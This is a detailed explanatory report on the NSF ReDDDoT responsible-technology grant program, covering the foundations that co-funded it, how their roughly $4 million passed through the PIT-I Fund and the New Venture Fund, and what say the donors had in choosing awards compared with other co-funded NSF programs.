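# The foundations that co-fund the NSF ReDDDoT program: Ford and its partners

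## What is ReDDDoT, and who are its private funders?

Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies, or ReDDDoT, is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research and education in most fields of science and engineering. The program pays teams drawn from universities, companies, nonprofits and community groups to work out how ethical, legal and social concerns can shape a technology while its makers are still designing it. NSF launched ReDDDoT in January 2024 with an expected budget of $16 million. Five private funders agreed to contribute: the Ford Foundation, Siegel Family Endowment, Pivotal Ventures, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Most of the money was public, as Inside Philanthropy reported in *Can Philanthropy and Government Work Together to Drive Socially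 Responsible Tech?*

### NSF, TIP and what Congress asked for

Congress created NSF in 1950. The agency gives grants to more than 2,000 colleges, school systems, businesses and other organizations, and runs no laboratories of its own. It receives about 55,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000 of them, according to *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), the solicitation (formal call for proposals) that opened the program.

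Most NSF directorates are built around a field such as biology or geosciences, but the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which leads ReDDDoT, works to move research into use. NSF (2022) announced TIP as its first new directorate in more than 30 years, and Congress wrote it into law that August in the CHIPS and Science Act. TIP's budget rose from $618 million in fiscal 2024 to $901 million in fiscal 2026, according to Widder (2026) in *IMHO*, a newsletter commentary on science policy. ReDDDoT's $16 million equals about 2.6 percent of the 2024 figure.

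NSF presented ReDDDoT as a response to the Act and described the program as aligned with Section 10398. In the solicitation, NSF wrote that Congress had called on TIP to lead in building partnerships among universities, nonprofits, industry, governments and civil society, and that this work includes "developing approaches to mitigate risks to society proactively."

The risk language is NSF's paraphrase. Section 10398, which the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* reproduces in full, is one sentence long and does not contain the word "risk." It requires NSF's director, "as appropriate," to consult specialists in the social side of science and technology and to give the public formal ways to comment, so that ethical, legal and societal considerations enter into TIP's priorities, its choice of awards and every stage of the projects it supports. The section governs how NSF runs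 TIP. It does not require a grant program on responsible technology or mention private funders.

ReDDDoT has a firmer basis in Section 10383 of the U.S. Code, which lists the activities that TIP's awards should support. These include partnerships with nonprofit and civil society organizations, and joint work with other directorates on questions affecting the safety, security or "social and ethical consequences" of new technologies. Another provision requires NSF to assess the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of proposed projects when it makes awards, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service.

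NSF reviewers have long judged proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit. Congress redefined the broader impacts criterion in 2010, at a time of what *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as general disappointment with its performance. The essay treats Section 10398 as a further elaboration of those earlier efforts.

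ReDDDoT is a reasonable way to carry out the Act, but NSF chose this approach itself. When NSF announced the first awards in September 2024, Erwin Gianchandani, the head of TIP, said that Congress had called on TIP to invest in "exactly this approach," which goes further than the Act's text. NSF could end ReDDDoT and still comply with Section 10398 if it kept consulting experts and the public in some other way.

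### The 2024 solicitation

NSF posted the solicitation, NSF 24-524, on January 9, 2024. The agency sought teams that spanned disciplines and sectors to study or demonstrate responsible ways of building technology in practice. The solicitation's stated goals included training the technical workforce in these methods and enabling communities, "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations," to take part from the earliest stages of design.

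ReDDDoT's subjects come from the CHIPS and Science Act. The Act's initial list of ten key technology areas, now in the U.S. Code, includes quantum information science and advanced materials. NSF chose three of the ten as priorities for 2024: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, and the prevention or mitigation of natural and human-caused disasters, which it interpreted broadly to include climate change and environmental sustainability. Applicants for workshop funding could choose from all ten areas or from the Act's five national challenges, such as workforce skills gaps.

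NSF offered four types of award in two phases:

| Award type | Expected number | Size of each award | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: planning grant | 10–12 | up to $300,000 | up to 2 years |
| Phase 1: translational research coordination network | 2 | up to $500,000 | 3–4 years |
| Phase 1: workshop | 8–10 | up to $75,000 | up to 1 year |
| Phase 2: project | 8–12 | $750,000–$1,500,000 | 3 years |

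NSF defines a translational research coordination network as a grant for starting a new community of practice around applied research, and did not allow it to be used to run an existing network. Planning grants were for finding partners and framing questions. NSF expected each planning team to be ready afterward to submit a Phase 2 proposal to "a future ReDDDoT program solicitation," so it designed the first round assuming there would be a second.

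Most of the budget was for the Phase 2 projects. If every Phase 1 award had reached its maximum, Phase 1 would have cost between $4.6 million and $5.4 million. That would have left about $11 million for 8 to 12 Phase 2 projects, or roughly $0.9 million to $1.4 million each. That amount would fund a university team and a few outside partners for three years, but it would cover little of the cost of building and deploying a technology at scale.

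NSF sought four kinds of work. Teams could do research, for example on how communities can govern a technology as it changes. They could try out a responsible approach on a particular technology, or develop tools such as audits and codes of conduct. They could also build what NSF called infrastructure, meaning courses, internships, clinics and lasting ties with the people a technology affects. In addition to NSF's usual criteria, reviewers were to consider whether the project met a real need in responsible technology, whether the team would share its results widely, and whether the team had the right members and a sound plan for involving others with a stake in the outcome.

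ReDDDoT was open to two-year and four-year colleges, US companies, nonprofits with ties to research or education, Tribal nations, and state, local and Tribal government offices devoted to innovation or to economic and workforce development. An organization could submit as many proposals as it liked. NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing, meaning that applicants could not offer to put their own money toward a project.

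Besides TIP, five directorates took part: biological sciences; computer and information science and engineering; geosciences; STEM education; and social, behavioral and economic sciences. NSF has since said it will close the social science directorate in fiscal 2027, and researchers and faculty have sued to stop it (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*).

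### Where AI comes in

AI was one of the three priority areas, but NSF reserved no share of the budget for it. The solicitation focuses throughout on how a technology affects people once it is in use and who gets a say in making it. Safety and security are two of the eleven values NSF listed as examples of what might guide a project, along with equity, transparency, accessibility and privacy. Vilas Dhar, president of the McGovern Foundation, described the program to Inside Philanthropy in similar terms, asking what deployment means for communities "facing vulnerability" and how it changes their access to services.

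NSF did not suggest loss of control or mass-casualty misuse as topics for ReDDDoT, so readers interested in AI safety are unlikely to find much about either. NSF ran a separate program on the safety of machine-learning systems, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the ReDDDoT solicitation lists among the alternatives that might suit some applicants better. Among the first ReDDDoT awards, the closest to catastrophic risk was a workshop on AI and biosecurity at Texas A&M University.

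### Public interest technology, and Ford's part in it

Public interest technology is the idea that connects NSF to these funders. NSF's solicitation defined it as "the study and application of technology expertise to advance the public interest" and listed it among the kinds of work that ReDDDoT would consider. The Ford Foundation models its version on public interest law, which takes up causes and clients the market serves badly. Ford counts artists, activists and members of affected communities as technologists alongside engineers, and it puts historically marginalized groups at the center. It also says these technologists sometimes question whether certain technologies should exist at all, while none of NSF's sample activities involves deciding against a technology.

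Ford did more than any other partner to establish public interest technology as a field. It says that its commitment grew out of work on internet rights in the early 2010s and that it has put more than $100 million into the field since 2016. In 2015 it gave the Mozilla Foundation $3.39 million for the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows, a program, described in Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good*, to bring technical people into public interest work. In 2019 Ford, the think tank New America and the Hewlett Foundation convened the Public Interest Technology University Network. It began with 21 colleges and universities, according to New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology*, and later grew to 48.

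The largest single commitment was the Public Interest Technology Catalyst Fund, for which Ford earmarked $50 million in 2019. Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* dates the spending to 2020–2022, or almost $17 million a year, slightly more than the expected budget of ReDDDoT's first round. Jenny Toomey, the fund's director, told Inside Philanthropy that universities will teach public interest technology permanently if the training demonstrably gives graduates more jobs and career paths to choose from. On this theory, philanthropy pays to show that the training works, and larger institutions then take over the cost. Michelle Shevin, who managed the fund, also helped found the NSF program, according to Ford Foundation's *Michelle Shevin*.

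### The five partners

The Ford Foundation is the oldest of the five. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936, and it is now best known for grants on social justice around the world. Technology is a modest but growing part of that work. In October 2025, the foundation joined Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years on AI for public benefit (Broadband Breakfast, *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort*, 2025).

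The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, by contrast, focuses mainly on technology. It is named after the founder of International Data Group, a publisher of computer magazines and market research, and funded with his money. In January 2022 it announced more than $9.7 million in grants for data science and AI in the public interest (*Foundation awards more than $9.7M to democratize data*, 2022). Its spending has since grown a good deal, to $75.8 million for 2025 if BriefGlance's *Beyond the AI Race*, a secondary source, is correct. The foundation also lends its grantees data scientists and AI specialists from its own staff.

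Pivotal Ventures is the company through which Melinda French Gates invests and gives money, chiefly to advance women in the United States. Before ReDDDoT, its link to this field was that it and the other partners backed the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund (PIT-I Fund), the pooled fund through which the partners' money reached NSF. NSF's release launching the program included statements from Ford, McGovern and Siegel, but not from Pivotal.

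Siegel Family Endowment is the philanthropy of David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma. It supports work on how technology changes learning, employment and civic life. In *Public Interest Technology at SFE*, the endowment criticizes technology companies for valuing speed and scale over trust and equity. It helped fund the university network's first grants in 2019, making it one of Ford's earliest allies among the ReDDDoT partners.

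The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which shorter lists of the partners tend to omit, is a private foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Both sit on its board. The fund held $1.59 billion in assets in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. One of the shorter lists is in NSF's September 2024 announcement, which credited partners "including" Ford, McGovern and Siegel but did not name Pivotal or the Schmidt fund. Because "including" leaves the list open, the omission is not evidence that either had withdrawn. All five partners appear in the solicitation, in NSF's launch release and in news coverage at the time, such as FedScoop's *NSF announces $16M program for responsible tech design with philanthropic partners*. NSF also required grantees to acknowledge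 all five in their publications.

A second confusion comes from the Schmidts' several organizations. Siegel and Inside Philanthropy both list Schmidt Futures, not the Schmidt fund, among the backers of the PIT-I Fund. Schmidt Futures is a philanthropic initiative run by a limited liability company that is a subsidiary of the Schmidt fund, according to Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions*. Schmidt Sciences, which took over the science work of Schmidt Futures in 2024, is another subsidiary, according to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*. It has since moved closer to technical AI safety than ReDDDoT ever did, with a $10 million research program that it lists in *News and Updates* under February 2025.

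"Schmidt Futures" in descriptions of the PIT-I Fund and "the Schmidt fund" in NSF's documents probably refer to the same contribution, but the corporate structure does not prove it. Schmidt Futures says that both charitable and non-charitable capital funded its past activities, so its share of the PIT-I Fund may not have come from the foundation's accounts.

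## What did the foundations commit, and why?

The foundations contributed $4 million, if the only public figure is correct. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Siegel Announces Partnership with New National Science Foundation Program*, the PIT-I Fund granted that amount, and ReDDDoT used it to "secure" $16 million from several NSF directorates. NSF did not state its partners' contribution in the solicitation, the launch release or its published answers to applicants' questions.

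$4 million is a small sum for these funders. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation alone gave away $73.5 million in 2024, according to its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), and Ford's Catalyst Fund was more than twelve times the size of the ReDDDoT grant.

### The PIT-I Fund and the New Venture Fund

Several foundations pay into the PIT-I Fund and make grants from it together. The Ford Foundation helped pay to set it up. It approved $2 million in August 2020 to develop the fund and design a way of governing its grantmaking, and another $3 million a year later for the same purpose. Inside Philanthropy reported that some of Ford's money came from the Catalyst Fund.

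The fund pays for what Siegel Family Endowment calls "essential infrastructure," meaning whatever helps the technology field respond to social needs. Its grants fall under four headings: shifting mindsets, innovation, capacity building and resourcing. The fund aims to get governments and companies to invest in technology for good themselves, so a grant that brought NSF into the field suited it well.

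The PIT-I Fund is legally a project of the New Venture Fund, a Washington nonprofit, and not an organization itself. As fiscal sponsor, the New Venture Fund holds and administers the project's money. It also provides its projects with human resources, legal, accounting and compliance services, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. In 2024 it took in $662 million and paid out $460 million in grants, according to its *NVF 2024 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025).

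Ford's grant records name the New Venture Fund as the recipient of its PIT-I Fund money, and McGovern's 2024 grant list names the New Venture Fund as the recipient of money for ReDDDoT. Siegel names the PIT-I Fund as the source of the $4 million. So the foundations paid the New Venture Fund, which held the money for the PIT-I Fund and presumably paid NSF. This arrangement probably reduced paperwork for everyone, since NSF could deal with one donor instead of five.

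It also makes the money harder to follow. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-of-center philanthropy, points out that the PIT-I Fund has no website and does not have to publish its own finances. The New Venture Fund must list its larger US grants in its yearly tax return, so a payment to NSF should appear there. But the return sorts grants by broad subject, such as "technology and innovation," not by project. An entry for NSF would confirm the size of a payment, but not which foundations supplied it or how NSF counted it.

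InfluenceWatch traces a few of the fund's earlier grants. The Federation of American Scientists lists the fund as a donor and used the fund's money for a public service fellowship at Georgetown University. The fund also sponsored a National Academy of Sciences committee on emerging technology in health and medicine. Those grants went to organizations that advise the government or train people to work on public policy. With ReDDDoT, the fund went further by helping to pay for a federal agency's own grants.

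### A quarter or a fifth of the money?

Siegel's sentence allows two readings, because it leaves open whether the $16 million includes the $4 million.

| Reading | Foundations | Public money | Total | Foundations' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $4 million is part of the $16 million | $4 million | $12 million | $16 million | 25% |
| The $4 million came on top | $4 million | $16 million | $20 million | 20% |

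On the first reading, the foundations paid $1 for every $3 of public money. On the second, they paid $1 for every $4.

Siegel describes the $16 million as money from NSF's directorates and the $4 million as the means of getting it, which supports the second reading. Most of the other evidence supports the first. In the solicitation, NSF set total funding at $16 million and wrote that the partners would contribute "for the purpose of funding proposals awarded under this solicitation." If the partners' money paid for those awards, and the awards were to total $16 million, the $4 million was part of the $16 million.

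The publicity at the time fits this too. In the headline of its launch release, NSF said that it and its philanthropic partners were jointly announcing $16 million. Pettit (2024), in *New funding opportunity in responsible tech from NSF and philanthropy*, forwarded an email promoting ReDDDoT whose unnamed writer expected the "total program" to distribute $16 million. When NSF (2024) answered applicants' questions that April, it described "a unified program supported by all of the partners" but did not separate public from private money.

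The first reading is more likely, so 25 percent is the better estimate. The solicitation set the program's budget, while Siegel was writing publicity that offered NSF's spending as proof that public interest technology had become a priority, and so had a reason to stress the public share. This is an inference from wording, and NSF's accounts of donated money for fiscal 2024 would confirm or refute it.

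Both readings also assume that the whole $4 million went to the first round, which may be wrong. Siegel described a single grant, but NSF wrote that the partners had "committed to providing annual contributions." The phrase is odd for a solicitation with one set of deadlines. NSF planned to make standard grants, which it normally funds in full at the start, so the awards did not call for yearly payments. NSF and its partners probably expected to hold a competition every year. MeriTalk reported that NSF later committed at least $16 million to a second round.

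If the partners meant the $4 million to cover two rounds equally, they put $2 million into the first, or an eighth of the $16 million. If that $2 million came on top of $16 million in public money, the total would be $18 million, close to what NSF eventually awarded. The match may well be a coincidence, because NSF could also have added its own money. The $4 million may instead have been the first of several yearly payments, in which case the partners promised more than any published figure shows. In all of these cases, public money covered at least three-quarters of the first round.

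### What each funder gave

Grant records have turned up for only two of the five funders, Ford and McGovern. All the grants in this table went to the New Venture Fund:

| Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | August 2020 | $2,000,000 | Develop the PIT-I Fund and design its governance |
| Ford Foundation | August 2021 | $3,000,000 | Same |
| Ford Foundation | May 2022 | $3,000,000 | Administer the PIT-I Fund and continue joint grantmaking |
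| Ford Foundation | September 2023 | $1,500,000 | Same as May 2022 |
| Ford Foundation | April 2024 | $2,103,000 | Same as May 2022 |
| Ford Foundation | October 2024 | $1,500,000 | Same as May 2022 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 2024 | $1,000,000 | Support NSF's ReDDDoT program |

Ford's six grants total $13.1 million, more than three times the $4 million grant to ReDDDoT. None of them mentions NSF. They supported the PIT-I Fund as a whole, including its running costs and its other grants, so Ford's share of the $4 million cannot be calculated from them.

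The grant dates also do little to show which money went to ReDDDoT. Ford approved $9.5 million before the program's launch in January 2024 and $3.6 million afterward. The September 2023 grant was still running at the launch and lasted until August 2024, so it could plausibly have supplied some of the money. The two later grants could also have contributed if the PIT-I Fund promised money in January and paid it over time. Adding up the grants may overstate Ford's net contribution, because New Venture Fund reported a $619,027 grant to the Ford Foundation in 2023, under "technology and innovation," without naming the project.

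McGovern's $1 million is the only one of these grants that names ReDDDoT, and McGovern made only four larger grants that year. If the full $1 million went toward the $4 million, McGovern paid a quarter rather than an equal fifth, and the other four funders paid an average of $750,000 each. But McGovern listed the grant under 2024, while Siegel described the $4 million as already in use in January of that year. The $1 million could be a late payment of McGovern's share of the original grant, a second yearly contribution, or partly a payment for outreach and administration that never reached NSF.

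McGovern had already given the New Venture Fund $1.5 million for the PIT-I Fund, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites McGovern's own grants page. Granted AI, a website that compiles grant data, lists another $1 million to the New Venture Fund in 2023 for ethical technology and "public interest technology infrastructure." This could be the ReDDDoT grant under another description. Two other grantees, Breaktime and Blue Star Families, appear at $1 million each in both that 2023 list and McGovern's 2024 list. McGovern may have repeated those grants, or the two lists may assign the same payments to different years.

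The shares of Siegel, Pivotal and the Schmidt fund remain unknown. Siegel names the PIT-I Fund's backers but does not say how much each gave. Private foundations have to itemize their grants in public tax returns, so it may be possible to find Siegel's share there, and the Schmidt fund's if it paid directly. Pivotal Ventures is a company and does not have to do this.

### Getting the government to pay

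Of the reasons the partners gave for joining NSF, the wish to bring more government funding to public interest technology best explains why they chose a federal agency. Inside Philanthropy reported that this was one of their main goals and described ReDDDoT as the government's "validation" of a young field. Siegel made the same point when it announced the $4 million. Toomey's theory of the Catalyst Fund is that larger institutions will take over what philanthropy has shown to work, and ReDDDoT extends that theory from universities to a federal agency.

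Siegel's word "secure" implies that NSF would not have spent the public money without the foundations' $4 million. There is some reason to believe this. Michelle Shevin of Ford helped found the program, and NSF had to get six directorates to take part. An outside donor with money and a worked-out idea can help a new program get into an agency's plans.

However, NSF had little need for the foundations' money. The $4 million equals about two-thirds of 1 percent of TIP's budget for fiscal 2024. Congress had already told TIP to support partnerships with civil society and work on the social consequences of technology. NSF also ran related programs, including Ethical and Responsible Research and Designing Accountable Software Systems, and the ReDDDoT solicitation recommended both as alternatives for some applicants. Some of the public money might have gone to similar research anyway. The two sides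 split the funding $3 to $1, but that ratio doesn't measure how much public spending each private dollar caused.

### A signal to companies and researchers

Shevin, then a senior program manager at Ford, made a different case to Inside Philanthropy. Shevin conceded that $16 million was "not a huge amount of money" but called the program a signal to companies, researchers and others that public interest design was becoming more important. Shevin was thinking particularly of people inside technology companies who already want to work this way and are "fighting for budget" with their bosses.

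The argument holds despite this concession, because who sends a signal can matter more than what it costs. NSF is one of the largest funders of research in the United States, and universities take its backing as evidence that the field is respectable. Researchers who win a grant can also show their departments that this work attracts federal money.

The argument is much weaker for companies. ReDDDoT neither required them to change anything nor offered them a customer for responsibly designed products. They could apply for grants, but the largest would have been minor income for a big technology firm. Shevin did not explain how the signal would persuade a manager who saw no connection between the program and the company's business. Regulation or government purchasing rules would give companies a more direct reason to change.

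The promise of annual contributions probably mattered more to Shevin's argument than the size of the first budget, because researchers have more reason to build a career around a program that runs every year than around a one-time competition.

### Bringing affected communities into design

In their public statements, the funders talked most about the people technology affects. Darren Walker, then Ford's president, warned in NSF's January 2024 launch release of "the danger unaccountable technology poses to social justice" and called ReDDDoT "a covenant between philanthropy and government." When NSF announced the first awards that September, he said responsible design was needed so that innovation "doesn't become just another word for inequality."

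Katy Knight, Siegel's president, was more concerned with what technologists overlook. Knight said in January 2024 that new technology too often arrives without discussion of its "negative impacts or unrealized potential," and hoped the program would bring in "new and often forgotten perspectives." Knight was therefore asking for useful technologies that the market neglects as well as protection from harmful ones.

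Vilas Dhar of McGovern gave the most practical explanation. In the launch release, Dhar said McGovern wanted AI, biotechnology and climate technologies that "advance equity, sustainability, and justice." Dhar told Inside Philanthropy that ReDDDoT might help by bringing together universities, which have technical skill, and civil society groups that know the communities concerned. Dhar also complained that public debate swings between "naive optimism" and fear, while too few people invest in technologies that solve actual problems.

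These aims overlap with NSF's. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the agency's director, promised in the same release to seek community input and build community values into technology. But the funders' language was more political, especially Walker's. NSF wrote mostly about public wellbeing and benefits and harms to society, while Walker presented the program as part of a struggle against inequality.

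Neither Pivotal nor the Schmidt fund appears to have explained, in the launch release or elsewhere, why it backed ReDDDoT. Their support for the PIT-I Fund suggests that they shared its general purpose, but it is unclear which of these reasons persuaded them.

### Reaching applicants new to NSF

The funders also wanted NSF's money to reach organizations that had never applied for it. Siegel Family Endowment said the partnership aimed to open NSF's application process to a wider range of groups. Siegel encouraged its contacts in public interest technology to apply and invited interested groups to get in touch. The email that Pettit forwarded included sample social media posts and newsletter text, and stressed that nonprofits and community organizations could apply.

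The foundations had relationships that NSF could not easily buy. They already knew many of the small nonprofits that might bring community knowledge to a project, and a call or email from a familiar funder may persuade a group to take part even if it would never read a federal solicitation. This help costs little and does not depend on whether the foundations paid 20 or 25 percent.

Applicants still faced practical obstacles that recruitment could not remove. Each had to be able to receive federal money, which could mean registering in SAM.gov, the government's system, before submitting a proposal and renewing the registration every year. A group without its own charitable status could lead a project, but its fiscal sponsor had to submit the proposal and receive the award. NSF offered to comment on one-page summaries and aimed to reply within five business days. It also confirmed that applicants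 could seek a large Phase 2 grant without first winning a smaller one. NSF held a webinar in February 2024, but its written answers to these questions are dated April 11, three days after the Phase 1 deadline and eleven days before the Phase 2 deadline. Unless NSF had posted an earlier version, newcomers seeking a planning grant or workshop had to apply without them.

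## How does foundation money pass through NSF, and what say does it buy?

The foundations' money became federal money before it reached any applicant. NSF controlled the PIT-I Fund's grant once it arrived, presumably through the New Venture Fund. NSF staff picked the reviewers, chose the projects and signed the grants. The partners had no vote, but they could read proposals and comment on them before NSF decided, a larger role than the 2024 solicitation suggests.

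### From proposal to award

ReDDDoT proposals went through NSF's ordinary merit review, which NSF describes in the solicitation. A program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, gets opinions on each proposal from outside experts, usually three to ten. The experts write individual reviews, meet as a panel, or both. Applicants may suggest reviewers or name people they don't want, but the program officer can ignore these requests.

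The reviewers only advise. The program officer weighs their advice along with other "appropriate factors" and recommends that NSF fund or decline the proposal. A division director acts on that recommendation. Approved proposals then go to a separate office, which checks their business, financial and policy implications, and a grants officer there makes the award. Only the grants officer can commit NSF's money, so applicants who hire staff based on a program officer's encouragement do so at their own risk.

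The program officer's recommendation is probably the step that matters most to a donor hoping to influence the outcome, because the reviewers' ratings do not bind the program officer and the grants officer does not rank projects.

### Gifts without conditions

NSF's power to take private money comes from one clause of federal law, 42 U.S.C. 1870(f), in the section titled *General authority of Foundation*. NSF may use donated funds only if donors give them "without restriction other than that they be used in furtherance of" the agency's general purposes. Congress added one exception in 2007, for prize competitions in basic research. NSF tells donors on its donations page that it treats their money as an "unconditional gift." It may turn a gift down, and it generally refuses money from anyone who does business with the agency or wants to.

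Read literally, the law does not allow a foundation to give NSF money on the condition that it be spent on responsible technology, let alone on a particular project. Yet NSF wrote in the solicitation that the partners' contributions were for ReDDDoT awards. Most likely, the gift was legally unconditional and the foundations were relying on NSF to do what it had announced. NSF may instead have treated ReDDDoT as within its general purposes, or used its separate power to make "contracts or other arrangements." The agreement between NSF and the PIT-I Fund does not appear to be public, so the legal basis remains uncertain.

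The New Venture Fund may have made this easier. Foundations sometimes use a fiscal sponsor when their own requirements do not fit federal rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*. The foundation can then hold the sponsor to its usual reporting and expected results. McGovern, for example, could earmark its $1 million for ReDDDoT in a grant to the New Venture Fund without placing any condition on NSF. It is not known whether the partners chose the arrangement for this reason.

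### Donated money in NSF's accounts

NSF keeps donations in a trust fund, apart from the money Congress appropriates. The fund received $26 million in fiscal 2025, according to the White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), the agency's chapter of the president's budget. That was about a third of 1 percent of the $7.2 billion Congress appropriated that year for NSF's main research account. The PIT-I Fund's $4 million would be 15 percent of a year's donations at that level, so the partners were large donors by NSF's standards, though they supplied a very small share of its research money.

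Donated money also stays available longer than most research funding. The U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances* lists the trust fund as "No Year" money, which does not expire, whereas most of the research appropriation proposed for fiscal 2027 would be available for two years. NSF can therefore save a gift for a later competition, and it ended fiscal 2025 with $25 million in uncommitted donations. But donations are still subject to federal budget controls. The White House budget office apportions the fund, meaning it approves how much NSF may spend and when. OpenOMB's *Donations*, a copy of the office's records, includes a $153 cut to the fund under sequestration, a system of automatic spending reductions.

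The budget reports all donations on a single line, so it does not show how much came from the PIT-I Fund. Award records may be more useful. NSF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Proposal Preparation and Award Administration* refers grantees to USASpending.gov, the federal spending database, to see how much each division paid toward an award. The record of an NSF grant from another program also names the account that supplied the money. If ReDDDoT's records do the same, adding up the amounts charged to the trust fund could show whether the foundations paid a quarter of the first round, a fifth, or less.

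NSF's main research account collected another $77 million from non-federal sources in fiscal 2025. The budget does not list the payers, so some partners' contributions may arrive through that account instead. Public award descriptions are less helpful. One abstract from another co-funded program, reproduced on the grant-search website GrantEngine, credits the private partner but omits the amount it contributed.

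### What the partners could see and say

In the solicitation, NSF reserved the right to share relevant information about proposals under consideration, including anonymized reviews, with the partners. It also said that the partners would not take part in merit review and did not intend to observe panels. On their own, these terms suggest that the foundations could only read what NSF shared with them.

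NSF went further in its April 2024 answers to applicants' questions, saying that the partners might receive this material "to provide their perspectives during the selection process," but that NSF would make the final decisions. The two statements are compatible because expert review and the choice of awards are separate steps at NSF. Together, they mean that the partners could give their views after the experts had given theirs, when the program officer had the most discretion.

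NSF sends applicants the anonymous reviews and an explanation of its decision, but it did not promise to pass on what the partners thought, so applicants might never have found out. There is no public account of how often the foundations commented or whether a comment ever changed an outcome.

The rules on conflicts of interest also have a gap. NSF tries to keep reviewers from having conflicts with the proposals they read, but the foundations' representatives were not reviewers. Neither the solicitation nor the answers to applicants explain what a foundation should do when it already funds an applicant. This was likely to come up, since Siegel had encouraged its own partners to apply.

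It would have been even more awkward if the New Venture Fund, which apparently delivered the foundations' gift, had applied for a ReDDDoT grant. It could have done so because it sponsors projects besides the PIT-I Fund, and under ReDDDoT's rules a sponsored project could apply only if its fiscal sponsor submitted the proposal. NSF's general reluctance to take money from would-be grantees should have discouraged this, and there is no sign that it happened.

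NSF promised to share grantees' project reports with the partners after the awards. Its sample wording for the required acknowledgment describes ReDDDoT as "jointly sponsored by" the agency and the foundations, though the foundations paid at most a quarter of the cost.

NSF expected the foundations to contribute every year, which gave them another source of influence. A donor who dislikes the first set of awards can decline to pay for the next. This threat was fairly weak for ReDDDoT, since NSF could have run a somewhat smaller program without the foundations' money.

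### Influence before the competition opened

The partners probably influenced ReDDDoT's purpose more than its choice of grantees. Michelle Shevin of Ford helped found the program, which welcomed work in Ford's own field, public interest technology. Siegel Family Endowment wrote that ReDDDoT "builds on" the PIT-I Fund and pointed to shared features, such as attention to a technology's whole life cycle and to the voices of marginalized communities. NSF's solicitation includes all of these features.

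Those aims influenced the competition more broadly than a comment on any single proposal could. They determined who would bother to apply, and NSF asked reviewers to judge whether each project met a need in responsible technology, so an excellent proposal on making a machine-learning system faster would have had little chance. The foundations also influenced who heard about the money, through Siegel's contacts and the publicity email that Pettit forwarded.

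The foundations may have given NSF a new idea, or they may have paid to expand one its staff already liked, since NSF already ran related programs. The public documents fit both accounts. In the launch release, which Ford also published, NSF described designing technology together with communities as a commitment that it and its partners shared. Shevin's part in founding the program is the best evidence that the foundations did more than pay.

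### Two other co-funded programs

NSF's rules on what a private partner may do vary by program. Its terms for an AI safety program and a wildfire program differ from ReDDDoT's.

The first is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF opened in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. The program funds research on guaranteeing that systems with machine-learning components behave safely, even in conditions their developers did not foresee. NSF expected to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). It announced that the first round came to $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. If that was the whole private contribution and NSF counted it within the $20 million, private money covered 25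 percent, the same share as the best estimate for ReDDDoT.

NSF barred employees of the AI program's two funders from taking part in proposals in any way, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing letters of support. ReDDDoT had no such ban. The AI program's funders could also observe the review process, which ReDDDoT's partners did not plan to do. But NSF wrote that the AI funders would "only observe," and did not invite their perspectives on which projects to select.

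The wildfire program, Fire Science Innovations through Research and Education (FIRE), gives partners a larger role. It funds research on how wildfires spread and how communities can withstand them. Its main philanthropic partner is the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, created by a co-founder of Intel and his wife. NASA and the Defense Department are also partners, according to NSF's *New Fire Science Innovations through Research and Educations funding opportunity*. NSF's *Fire Science Innovations through Research and Education (FIRE)* says that NSF manages the review "in consultation with partner organizations" and lists program directors from the Moore Foundation and Google beside NSF's own.

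| Program | Private partners | Partners' part in choosing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Observe the review; NSF decides |
| ReDDDoT | Ford, McGovern, Pivotal, Schmidt fund, Siegel | Stay out of merit review, but may comment during selection; NSF decides |
| FIRE | Moore Foundation, Google | NSF consults them during the review |

Partners in all three programs may see proposals and unattributed reviews.

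FIRE operates under a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding agreement that sets out how the parties will work together. At a panel hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, people from NSF and the Moore Foundation credited FIRE's success to a simple structure, shared review and clear roles. They had also talked and experimented together for some time before signing anything. Giving partners a larger role makes the choice of research less independent of the people paying for it, but a foundation with experts on fire can plausibly improve the choice of fire research. ReDDDoT falls between the other two programs in how independent that choice is.

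### The Strategic Partnerships Hub and the 2025 summit

NSF created its Strategic Partnerships Hub in 2024 to make such arrangements easier. The Hub is part of TIP but works across the agency's directorates, and it is the first point of contact for foundations. It handles co-funding as well as partnerships that involve no money, such as data sharing. ReDDDoT's partners had already committed by January 2024, so the Hub probably had little to do with the original deal.

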